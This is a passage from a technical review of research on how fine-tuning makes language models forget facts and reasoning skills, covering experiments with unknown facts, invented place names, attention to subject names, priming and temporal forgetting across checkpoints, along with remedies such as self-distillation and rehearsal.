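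After 50 epochs on Unknown facts alone, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had originally answered correctly with all ten prompts. The score for the whole test fell by only 11.7 points. A third of the test questions were Unknown from the start, so the model had no correct answers to lose on them, and its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions rose from 6.5% to 12.2%. Harmon and colleagues count question by question to expose losses that the overall score understates.

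### Choosing what to train on

These results suggest two simple precautions: stopping training early and removing Unknown facts from the data. Early stopping takes no extra work, but it is harder to apply when a model is learning many tasks with different best stopping points. Filtering requires testing what the model knows, which took Gekhman and colleagues more than 15 million queries for their full dataset.

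Another option is to keep the Unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". With the half-and-half training set, this removed the late decline in accuracy. Of the questions it answered, the model got 61.8% right both at early stopping and after 50 epochs. But at early stopping it answered only 58.7% of the test questions, so it got about 36% of all the questions right and about 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong with ordinary training.

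Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts, which a model half knows, gave the best overall accuracy, mainly because it taught the model to answer other questions it had been unsure of. But it can still make a model forget facts it knew well. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune two open models, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, only on MaybeKnown facts. Of the 34,426 facts that were HighlyKnown to Qwen2-7B before training, 3,952 dropped to MaybeKnown and 3,192 dropped lower, about 21% in total. For LLaMA3-8B, the total was 14%, including only 1% that fell below MaybeKnown.

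Some of this movement is noise, because one wrong answer in ten is enough to move a fact to a lower category. Li and colleagues sorted the facts again with the original model to see how much the categories shifted by chance, and concluded that fine-tuning caused a significant part of the change. They also recommend a second round of training on the facts that became MaybeKnown, mixed with a sample of HighlyKnown ones as rehearsal.

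### A replication in newer models

Gekhman and colleagues had tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion). They simplified the design by dropping the two middle categories from the training data. They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tracked its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts held out of training.

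The smallest model learned the question format within an epoch or two, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. When the Unknown facts were left out of training, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed steady and finished at 95.8%. The larger models followed the same pattern but lost less, ending at 85% to 86% on the held-out facts, 11 to 12 points below their accuracy after training on known facts alone.

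Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less firmly. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell from about 64% to 43%. WeaklyKnown facts were an exception. The model answered about 15% to 17% of those questions correctly before fine-tuning and about 14% after training on the full mixture, but only 4% to 5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. Leaving out new facts therefore doesn't protect WeaklyKnown ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts may make weakly known ones harder to retrieve, but they didn't test this explanation.

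The damage depends on more than the number of new facts. In a further experiment with invented place names, it depended heavily on how closely the new names resembled real ones.

### Two remedies and their costs

Kaplan and colleagues looked for ways to fine-tune a model without this loss. They compared several methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the best setting they found for each weight penalty and for LoRA.

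| Method | New facts learned | Held-out old facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (pulls all weights towards zero) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for moving away from an earlier copy's weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training the attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

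The weight penalties and LoRA recovered at most about 5 of the 15 lost points. Elastic weight consolidation normally uses the old training data to identify which weights matter, but the researchers had to use a sample of known facts in place of the pre-training data. A stronger version raised accuracy on the old facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

Training only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Each block of the model contains attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. When the researchers froze everything except the attention layers, the model still learned the question format and answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, compared with 99.0% under standard fine-tuning, but it learned just 1%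 of the new facts. This method suits developers who want to change how a model answers without teaching it new facts.

According to an appendix, training all the attention layers is not enough to prevent forgetting, and only training a single weight matrix within them works. This contradicts the results for the small model, which scored 93.1% with all the attention layers trained and between 90.1% and 92.7% with a single matrix trained. It is therefore unclear how well this remedy works in larger models.

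Self-distillation let the model learn new facts and keep most of the old ones. The model first trains for one epoch on known facts, to learn the format. The researchers freeze a copy of it at that point, called the teacher, and continue training the model on known and Unknown facts with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from the teacher's. The weight on $L_{\text{distill}}$ is $\lambda$, which Kaplan and colleagues set to 1. Both losses use only the fine-tuning data, so the method doesn't need the original pre-training text.

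One might expect the teacher to block new learning, since it doesn't know the new facts either. A simplified case shows why it doesn't. Suppose that the answer is a single token $y$, that $\lambda$ is 1, and that the model and the teacher compare their probabilities directly. (Kaplan and colleagues sharpened both sets of probabilities first, which changes the exact numbers.) If the teacher gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives it

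$$q_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{1}[i=y] + p_i\right)$$

Suppose the teacher assigns a 40% probability to an unfamiliar town being in Texas and almost none to the correct answer. The loss is lowest when the model assigns 50% to the correct answer and 20% to Texas. The model has learned the fact, since the correct answer is now the most likely, but the other answers keep their old proportions relative to each other. Standard fine-tuning would keep pushing their probabilities towards zero.

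With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts finished about 2 points below its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Both larger models stayed at about 95%. Self-distillation takes extra computation because the teacher also has to process the training data. A larger $\lambda$ protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones. When the teacher was the model from before any fine-tuning, learning was slowest and accuracy on old facts was lowest, perhaps because that teacher had not yet learned the question format.

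### From trivia questions to ordinary fine-tuning data

Developers rarely fine-tune a model on thousands of isolated facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and replies in which facts appear only in passing. They trained the smallest model for five epochs and tested it on 229 factual questions that it had answered reliably beforehand. They also had another language model rate the quality of its replies to 200 instructions.

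With standard fine-tuning, accuracy on the factual questions rose from 82% to 86.9% after three epochs, then fell to 79.5% by the end. Self-distillation finished at 85.2% and attention-only training at 86.0%. The judge preferred the original model's replies to the reference replies 38.8% of the time. That rate rose to 50.5% after standard fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training.

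The direction agrees with the controlled experiment, but this is much weaker evidence. The fall from the peak amounts to 17 questions, and the net loss from the starting point is only six. Differences of one or two points in the judge's scores mean little, because the unchanged model scored anywhere from 37.8% to 39.8% in repeated tests. Still, the timing is a warning about early stopping. The judge's ratings were best after the fourth epoch, when factual accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%, so a developer who chose the stopping point by the quality of the replies would have missed the loss. (Harmon and colleagues also found losses on questions about culture and knowledge after ordinary post-training.)

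### Facts learned in one round of fine-tuning and lost in the next

The facts in these experiments came from pre-training, but someone who updates a model repeatedly also needs it to keep what it learned in the previous update. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) took 2,000 facts that were new to Llama 3 8B and trained the model on them until it got them all right. They then trained it on a second dataset and retested it on the first 2,000 facts.

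| Facts learned first | Still correct after other facts | Still correct after chat, code or maths | Still correct after other facts, with REMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 39.8% | 57.9% | 88.9% |
| Questions about obscure people and things | 47.0% | 58.4% | 84.9% |
| Random pairs of eight-character strings | 13.5% | 38.9% | 53.2% |

On average, learning more facts did more damage than learning to chat, write code or solve maths problems. Chen and colleagues see this as support for the idea that similar tasks interfere with each other most. But the damage varied widely between datasets of the same kind. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell to 9.4% after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only to 87.6% after training on MATH, a set of harder ones. Something other than new facts must explain that difference.

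The amount of forgetting also differed greatly between models. After learning other facts, Mistral 7B still answered 83.2% of the trivia questions correctly, averaged over three datasets, while Llama 3 8B answered 37.8%. Mistral was no better with the random strings, where it kept only 15.0%.

Chen and colleagues tested rehearsal by mixing a tenth of the original facts into the second round of training. When the new data in that round also consisted of facts, accuracy on the original set didn't rise above 60%. They suggest that rehearsing one fact does little for another because facts are largely unrelated. Rehearsal worked much better when the second dataset contained no facts, and in one comparison it raised accuracy from 40.1% to 83.9%. Since the model had rehearsed only a tenth of the original facts, many of the others can't have been completely erased.

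Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called REMIX, which adds random sequences of words to the first round of training and general text to the second, with two extra examples for every original one. The added data includes none of the original facts. The choice of text for each round matters. With general text added to the first round alone, the model scored 8.8% on the trivia questions after learning other facts, compared with 39.8% with no additions. REMIX helped less when the second dataset contained chat, code or maths, raising the trivia score only from 57.9% to 62.0%.

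Chen and colleagues also tried a penalty much like self-distillation, but it raised accuracy on the trivia questions only from 37.8% to 38.9%, averaged over three sets of new facts, while elastic weight consolidation reached 48.9%. The choice of teacher may explain why this result differs from Kaplan and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues kept the model close to what they call the original reference model. If this was the model before the first round, it had never learned the facts that the penalty was supposed to protect.

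### Forgetting during pre-training itself

A model could also forget facts during pre-training, before any fine-tuning. This is hard to measure because the model keeps improving at language in general. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, began by looking for it with perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text (the exponential of its average loss per token). They trained GPT-2, a small model by current standards, on about 13 billion tokens from one general collection of text and then on about 49 billion from another. Perplexity on the first collection kept falling during the second stage, so it showed no sign of forgetting.

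Common words and simple phrases make up most of any text, and the model gets better at predicting them whatever text it is trained on. Liao and colleagues therefore selected passages about named people, places and other entities that appeared often in the first collection and less often in the second. In one test, they gave the model the 32 tokens before a name and checked whether the name appeared in the next 32 tokens it generated. In another, they gave it a passage ending with the name and counted how many of the next 32 tokens it generated matched the original. Both scores fell markedly when training on the second collection began, and they recovered only slowly.

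This shows forgetting after a change of data. Liao and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to normal pre-training on mixed text. After one epoch of pre-training, they trained the model repeatedly on selected passages, then went back to ordinary text from the same source. Its recall of the passages dropped steeply even though the kind of text hadn't changed. More repetition raised scores at first, but much of the advantage disappeared with further training. Briefly retraining on the passages every 1,000 steps worked better than training on them for 100 epochs at the start.

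Replaying old passages during shuffled pre-training had a much smaller effect. GPT-2 produced the missing name in 0.53% of about 200,000 test passages without replay and in 0.55% with the best replay method. That difference is roughly 45 passages and could be due to chance. Even immediately after training on the test passages, the model produced the name only 1.4% of the time. It also scored 23% on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing would give 25%. A model this weak had few facts to forget, and Liao and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat the experiments on a larger one.

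## Why new facts disturb old ones

Fine-tuning a model on the locations of enough obscure towns makes it wrong about places it used to get right, even when the new facts don't contradict the old ones. For example, a town being in Greece doesn't conflict with Milan being in Italy. Kaplan and colleagues consider three possible causes.

One possible explanation is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's behaviour. SFT trains the model to answer every training question, including those whose answers it had no way of knowing, so it may learn to produce answers with no basis in its knowledge. If so, unfamiliar facts should do about the same harm whatever their subject.

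Another possible explanation is limited capacity. A network of fixed size can store only so much, and one that is nearly full must overwrite old facts to store new ones. If this is right, the network should forget more as it learns more new facts, and it should forget old facts of every kind.

The last possible cause is interference, in which the weight updates for a new fact also disturb similar facts stored in the same weights. If so, new facts that resemble old ones should cause most of the forgetting, and facts unlike any the model has learned should cause little, however many there are. These causes could operate together, but an experiment can distinguish them by varying the number of new facts separately from their resemblance to old ones.

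### A test with invented places

Kaplan and colleagues ran this experiment with places that don't exist. Every question had the form "Which country is X located in?", so only the name changed. They made some names by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining them, so Bergamo and Pasadena became "Bergadena". Other places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country, using each country about equally often. They then trained the model on between a thousand and a million of these facts and measured how far its accuracy on known facts, which were held out of training, fell from a peak of about 98%.

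The model learned all the invented facts in every condition. Training on a million name-like places lowered its score on the held-out facts by 39 percentage points, while training on identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale. The choice of answers made little difference. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels, a million name-like places still lowered the score by 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers lowered it by about 4.

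They also created intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of identifiers. With ten thousand facts of each kind, forgetting was 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 with two tokens replaced, 7.2 with one replaced and 10.3 for fully name-like places. Before any fine-tuning, the average cosine similarity between the model's last-layer representations of these names and those of real cities (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) rose in the same order, from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71.

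Fine-tuning also moved the representations of the held-out names. They drifted by about 5% during the first epoch in every condition, while the model was learning the question format. With identifiers the drift stopped there, but with name-like places it continued to about 11%. The held-out names changed position relative to one another instead of shifting as a block.

A change in behaviour alone can't explain these results, because every invented fact was new to the model and training on each one rewarded an answer. A weaker version of this explanation might still be right. Identifiers are easy to tell from names, so a model could learn to guess after "Loc_" and still recall facts about Milan. But that version also depends on how closely the new names resemble the old ones.

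A rough calculation shows that limited capacity is an unlikely cause here. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical capacity of a language model at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which gives at least 3 billion bits for the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kaplan and colleagues used. Picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million assignments need less than 0.3% of that capacity. A model with any significant spare capacity could store them, and in a full model both kinds of name should have caused about the same amount of forgetting.

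Limited capacity does cause forgetting in models that are close to full. Marek and colleagues pre-trained two language models with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by losing English, and when the penalty was strong, heavily trained models failed to reach the Spanish target. These models are about 250 times smaller than the one in the place-name experiment. Even among small models, Marek and colleagues found that rehearsal reduced forgetting more than extra size did.

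### A memory made of products

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, which pairs a key with an answer. The key $k_x$ is the vector that represents subject $x$ inside the model, such as Milan. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has an output vector $u_y$. Multiplying an answer vector by a key gives a matrix, and the memory is the sum of these matrices over all stored facts:

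$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$. To answer a question about $x$, the model computes a score for every candidate answer and picks the highest:

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x = \sum_{x'} \left(u_y \cdot u_{f(x')}\right)\left(k_{x'} \cdot k_x\right)$$

If all the keys were perpendicular, every product $k_{x'} \cdot k_x$ would be zero except the one for $x$ itself, and no fact would interfere with another. Real keys overlap, so a question about Milan also retrieves a little of what the memory stores about similar places.

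Fine-tuning writes new facts into the same matrix. For a new subject with correct answer $a$, one step of gradient descent adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_{\text{new}}^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. As the model learns the fact, $\bar u$ approaches $u_a$ and the updates shrink towards zero. Until then, each one also changes the scores for an old subject:

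$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) = \eta\; u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)\;\times\;\left(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}}\right)$$

The last factor, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the update carries over to the old fact. Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, and the model starts out giving Italy a 40% probability and Greece almost none. If all vectors have length 1 and the answer vectors are perpendicular, the step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by $\eta$ and lowers Italy's by $0.4\eta$. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.71 with Bergadena's, Greece's score for Milan rises by $0.71\eta$ and Italy's falls by $0.28\eta$. Italy's lead shrinks by about $0.99\eta$, and if it disappears, the model places Milan in Greece.

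The new places belong to many countries, so their pushes on Milan go in different directions and partly cancel, as in a random walk. The typical size of the total therefore grows with the square root of the summed squares. For $M$ new facts whose keys have overlaps $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_M$ with the old key, the sum is

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_j^2 = M \times (\text{average squared overlap})$$

and the probability of forgetting the old fact is

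$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and $g$ is a decreasing function. A fact is less likely to be forgotten if its answer had a large lead, which is consistent with the heavier forgetting of facts the model had only partly learned. The risk of forgetting rises with the learning rate, the number of new facts and how closely they resemble the old one.

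### Checking the law against the measurements

Kaplan and colleagues report the cosines and the losses but not $S$ for each condition. The values of $S$ below are rough estimates from their figures, calculated by squaring each average cosine and multiplying by the number of facts.

| Invented places | Number of facts | Average cosine | Calculated $S$ | Forgetting (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 10,000 | 0.45 | 2,025 | 2.1 |
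| Two tokens replaced | 10,000 | 0.58 | 3,364 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 10,000 | 0.64 | 4,096 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 10,000 | 0.71 | 5,041 | 10.3 |
| Identifiers | 1,000,000 | 0.45 | 202,500 | about 4 |
| Name-like | 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 504,100 | 39 |

The law correctly ranks the losses among the sets of ten thousand facts. But a million identifiers accumulate 40 times as much squared overlap as ten thousand name-like places and cause less than half the forgetting. Averaging the cosines before squaring them can't explain the mismatch. It can only underestimate the total, so the true figure for the identifiers is at least 202,500, while the figure for ten thousand places can't exceed 10,000 because a cosine can't exceed 1. Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap between identifiers and real cities as negligible, but the identifiers' average cosine is 0.45, well over half the 0.71 for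 name-like places.

Part of that 0.45 may be harmless. The representations in a network may share a component that has nothing to do with what each one stands for. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, build this into their own model of factual memory by giving each key a common part $\mu$ and a part $e_i$ specific to the fact:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i$$

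Every pair of keys then has an overlap of about $\alpha$, plus whatever their specific parts share. Putting the constant $\alpha$ into the leak formula and adding up the new facts gives the effect of the common part on an old fact's scores:

$$\eta\,\alpha\; u_y \cdot \sum_{j} (u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)$$

The sum is the difference between the total of the correct answers and the total of the model's predictions. If the new places are spread evenly across the world's countries and the model's guesses are spread similarly, the two totals nearly cancel, however many places there are. The law doesn't account for this because it squares the overlaps before adding them, so they can't cancel.

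If the whole 0.45 is common to every pair, subtracting it from each cosine leaves 0, 0.13, 0.19 and 0.26. $S$ then becomes 0 for any number of identifiers; 169, 361 and 676 for the other sets of ten thousand; and 67,600 for a million name-like places. These values match the order of the losses, except that the identifiers still cause a loss of 2 to 4 points. However, this adjustment was made after the losses were known, and nobody has shown that all of the identifiers' overlap is common to every pair. A simple test would be to subtract the average representation and recalculate the cosines.

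The common part does do harm when the new answers all push the model in the same direction. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. When the new facts overlapped with both old sets, recall of both declined slowly. When they overlapped with only one set, recall of the other collapsed early. It partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, although the model never saw the old ones again, and then slowly declined. In their account, the common part moves all the old representations together, which hides the old facts without destroying them, while changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss. The place-name experiment fits the second kind of change, since its countries were evenly spread and its held-out names moved relative to one another.

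Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. That prediction fails for the million identifiers, at least when it is based on the raw cosines. Two of the simplifying assumptions are also false in the experiment. The derivation holds the keys fixed, but fine-tuning moved them. It gives every new fact a different answer, but thousands of places shared each country. The experiments strongly support the finding that similar names do more damage, but the formula for how the damage adds up is much less certain.

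### Attention to the name in the question

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked instead at how the model processes the question. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. Using continued pre-training, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts about 2,000 of them, leaving the other 1,000 new to the model. They then used half of the 2,000 for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing.

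They then compared a model fine-tuned only on known facts with models for which one type of fact was entirely new. When birth years were new, accuracy on the test people's birth years was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% for the all-known model. When universities were new, accuracy on universities was 17.9%, compared with 44.2%. Accuracy on the other types barely fell, probably because the training data still included known examples of them. It included no such examples of real questions from Wikidata, and accuracy on those was between 14.3% and 17.9%, down from 19.9%. The relative loss on the affected type was even larger in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, at 81% and 74%, though the training settings differed.

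New facts did more harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same type. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts of one type with new ones, and either kept the remaining known facts in training or removed them. When they kept the known facts, accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply once new facts dominated. It fell steeply even at 5% replacement when they removed the known facts. However, removing the known facts also removes the examples from which a model learns to answer that type of question, so the lower accuracy may partly reflect a lack of practice. Comparing the results with a model fine-tuned on no questions of that type would help separate the two effects.

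Dang and colleagues measured the model's attention to the person's name. An attention layer gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so less weight on the name means more on the surrounding words. Just before the model produced the fact, the weight on the name fell as the share of new facts rose, and accuracy fell with it. A model that puts less weight on "Darreus Hsiao" and more on "What major did ... study?" is likely to answer with another person's major.

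To test whether the change in attention caused the errors, Dang and colleagues penalised the model for changing the outputs of its attention layers. This reduced the losses in accuracy on the type with new facts and on the Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy was higher. Dang and colleagues say that training on known facts normally increases attention to names, and that the penalty prevents this increase too. That may be true, but the penalty may still have worked by limiting changes to the model in general.

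The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained models on new facts through reasoning questions, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number, and then tested them on variants:

| Test question compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Drop in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8 |
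| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9 |

Rewording the question made much more difference than changing its meaning, but the changes of meaning were small. For example, asking whether the year is even instead of odd still requires the same fact about the same person.

Adding a small number of known facts late in training repaired much of the damage. Dang and colleagues started with training data made up entirely of new facts and added known facts at the end, equal to 5%, 10% or 20% of the total. At 20%, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and attention to names recovered. Mixing the same examples in throughout training worked less well. The repair extended to types of fact that the added examples didn't cover, so it can't have depended on rehearsing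 those facts.

### Subjects, wording and the place of the damage

Kaplan's and Dang's teams agree that similarity spreads the damage and that the number of new facts matters less than one might expect. But Kaplan's team attributes the spread to similar subject names, while Dang's team attributes it to similar wording around the names.

Each team varied the kind of similarity that the other held fixed. Kaplan and colleagues worded all their questions the same way, and a million identifiers still did little harm, so shared wording isn't enough on its own. Dang and colleagues drew the names of known, new and test people from the same pools, with about 12 people to each surname, so their new subjects always resembled the old ones. The results are compatible if serious damage requires both similar wording and similar subjects. That would make sense if the key in the associative memory represented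 the name in the context of a particular question. An experiment that varied both wording and subjects could test this explanation.

The two accounts also place the damage in different parts of the network, and the evidence favours the stored facts over attention. Kaplan and colleagues froze the attention layers and trained only the feed-forward networks. The model learned 94.1% of the new facts and its accuracy on held-out old facts fell to 78.2%, almost the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the attention layers had prevented both the learning and the loss. Attention can still shift when its weights are frozen, because later layers receive altered inputs, so the fall in attention to names may result from changes elsewhere in the network.

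The late repair is harder to explain as interference with individual facts, because training on known facts about some people restored recall of facts about others. It fits better with the shift that Palit and colleagues describe, which all the representations share. Training on a variety of known facts could reverse that shift and restore recall of facts that the added examples never mention. Neither team tested this connection.

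### New answers in unrelated places

Interference should also make new answers turn up where they don't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, observed this by teaching models one odd text at a time, 1,320 in all. One text claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model described polluted water as often muddy brown but possibly vermilion, and used the same word for sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it by how many times more likely the new word becomes, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme:

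$$\text{priming} = \text{average of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{word} \mid \text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{word} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, as we would expect if new facts disturb old ones in proportion to their similarity.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the word in its text before training. Words with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, while more probable words caused very little. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the texts so that intermediate ideas led up to the improbable word, median priming fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two, and the models still learned the texts.

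Sun and colleagues say they still do not know why surprising words cause more priming. The obvious explanation is that a surprising word needs a bigger update, which leaks more. Priming should then rise with memorisation of the text, but over the first five training steps it did so only in PaLM 2, not in Llama or Gemma. The team's other remedy, discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes, also fits poorly with the associative-memory account. It cut median priming in PaLM 2 by 96% and left memorisation largely intact. In the leak formula, a single update stores the new fact and disturbs its neighbours in a fixed proportion, so weakening one effect should weaken the other. The pruning result suggests that, in a real network, partly different weight changes cause the two effects.

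## Reasoning: lost solutions and weaker chains of thought

A model can know every fact that a problem requires and still get the problem wrong. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give the example of a boy with five cards whose brother has three fewer, and ask how many they have together. The problem supplies both numbers, so a model that answers 8 instead of 7 has not forgotten a fact. Further training can damage its reasoning in four ways:

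| What the model loses | What happens on the card problem | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | It answers 8 | Compare final answers before and after training |
| The quality of the steps | It skips the subtraction, contradicts itself or repeats the question | Rate the steps and count them |
| The link between steps and answer | It would give the same answer whatever the steps said | Cut or alter the steps and see whether the answer changes |
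| The habit of reasoning | It answers at once, with no steps | Count the replies that contain a complete chain of thought |

A forgotten fact can also cause an error in a chain of thought. When a model fails a question on GPQA, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, it may have forgotten a constant or lost the ability to combine what it knows. Researchers could distinguish the two by putting the necessary facts in the prompt. If the model then succeeds, it had lost only the facts. Most studies report only ordinary test scores. Their mathematics results are therefore better evidence about reasoning than their science results, because mathematics questions usually contain most of what the model needs.

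### Problems solved during training and failed at the end

Even training meant to improve reasoning makes a model fail some problems it used to solve. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 published reasoning models with the models their developers had started from, using GPQA and two sets of mathematical problems, OlympiadBench and MATH-500. OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, up from 42.5% for its starting model, but on 9.2% of the test's problems the starting model had been right and OpenR1-Qwen-7B was wrong. Averaged over the three tests, the share of problems lost in this way ranged from 6.1% to 16.0% across the models.

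To see when the losses happened, Li and colleagues trained three Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 4,000 mathematical problems. They trained each model once with SFT and once with GRPO, an RL method that scores several answers to the same problem against one another. They saved eight checkpoints, or copies of the weights, during each run and tested them all. A question counted towards "temporal forgetting" if some checkpoint answered it correctly but the final one did not:

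$$\text{temporal forgetting} = \text{share ever correct} - \text{share correct at the end}$$

The results for the general 7-billion-parameter model were as follows, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Training and test | Correct at the end | Ever correct | Temporal forgetting | Share of final errors once solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% | 32% |
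| RL, MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% | 60% |
| RL, GPQA | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% | 62% |
| SFT, OlympiadBench | 40.1% | 55.8% | 15.7% | 26% |
| SFT, MATH-500 | 69.8% | 86.6% | 16.8% | 56% |
| SFT, GPQA | 25.3% | 81.4% | 56.1% | 75% |

Across all the models and these three tests, temporal forgetting ranged from 6.4% to 56.1% of all questions. The abstract describes these figures as shares of the final errors, which doesn't match the paper's own definition. As a share of the final errors, the range is about 17% to 75%.

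The models gained and lost individual solutions from one checkpoint to the next. Li and colleagues distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting because their models mostly improved overall. The models were also trained on mathematics throughout, so no unrelated task was displacing the old ability.

### How much of this could be chance

A model that sometimes solves a problem and sometimes fails it will show temporal forgetting even if training changes nothing. Suppose it has the same probability $p$ of solving a problem at each of eight checkpoints, and the outcomes are independent. The probability that it fails at the end after succeeding at least once is

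$$(1-p)\left[1-(1-p)^7\right]$$

This comes to 47% for a problem the model solves one time in ten, and 50% for one it solves half the time. The true figures should be lower, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and their outcomes are therefore not independent. Even so, a large score does not necessarily mean a large loss of ability.

Guessing makes the GPQA figures especially doubtful. Each question has four options, so pure guessing would give $p = 0.25$ and temporal forgetting of 65%. Li and colleagues' largest figure, 56.1%, comes from a model whose final score was 25.3%, about what guessing would give. In the comparison of published models, DeepScaleR-1.5B lost 15.7% of the GPQA questions, but the correction for lucky guesses that Harmon and colleagues use attributes 13.6 points of that to chance. After this correction, none of the 13 models has a GPQA loss above 6 points.

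The mathematical tests mostly ask for a number or an expression, which is hard to guess. Li and colleagues also used greedy decoding to reduce random variation, so a checkpoint gives the same answer to a problem every time. But a slight change in the weights can still alter an early token and, with it, the rest of the solution, so a problem near the edge of the model's ability can alternate between solved and unsolved from one checkpoint to the next.

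A better control would sample eight attempts at each problem from the final checkpoint and count how often the last attempt failed after an earlier one had succeeded. Only temporal forgetting above that rate would be evidence of change during training. One could also estimate each checkpoint's success rate from many samples, use half of the samples to identify problems that appear forgotten, and measure the decline in the other half. Separate samples are needed because problems selected for their earlier success tend to show worse results when retested, even if the model has not changed.

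Li and colleagues ran something close to a control when they tested their remedy, temporal sampling. Instead of drawing every answer from the final checkpoint, they took turns between the eight. If checkpoint $j$ solves a problem with probability $r_j$ and makes $k_j$ attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{8}(1-r_j)^{k_j}$$

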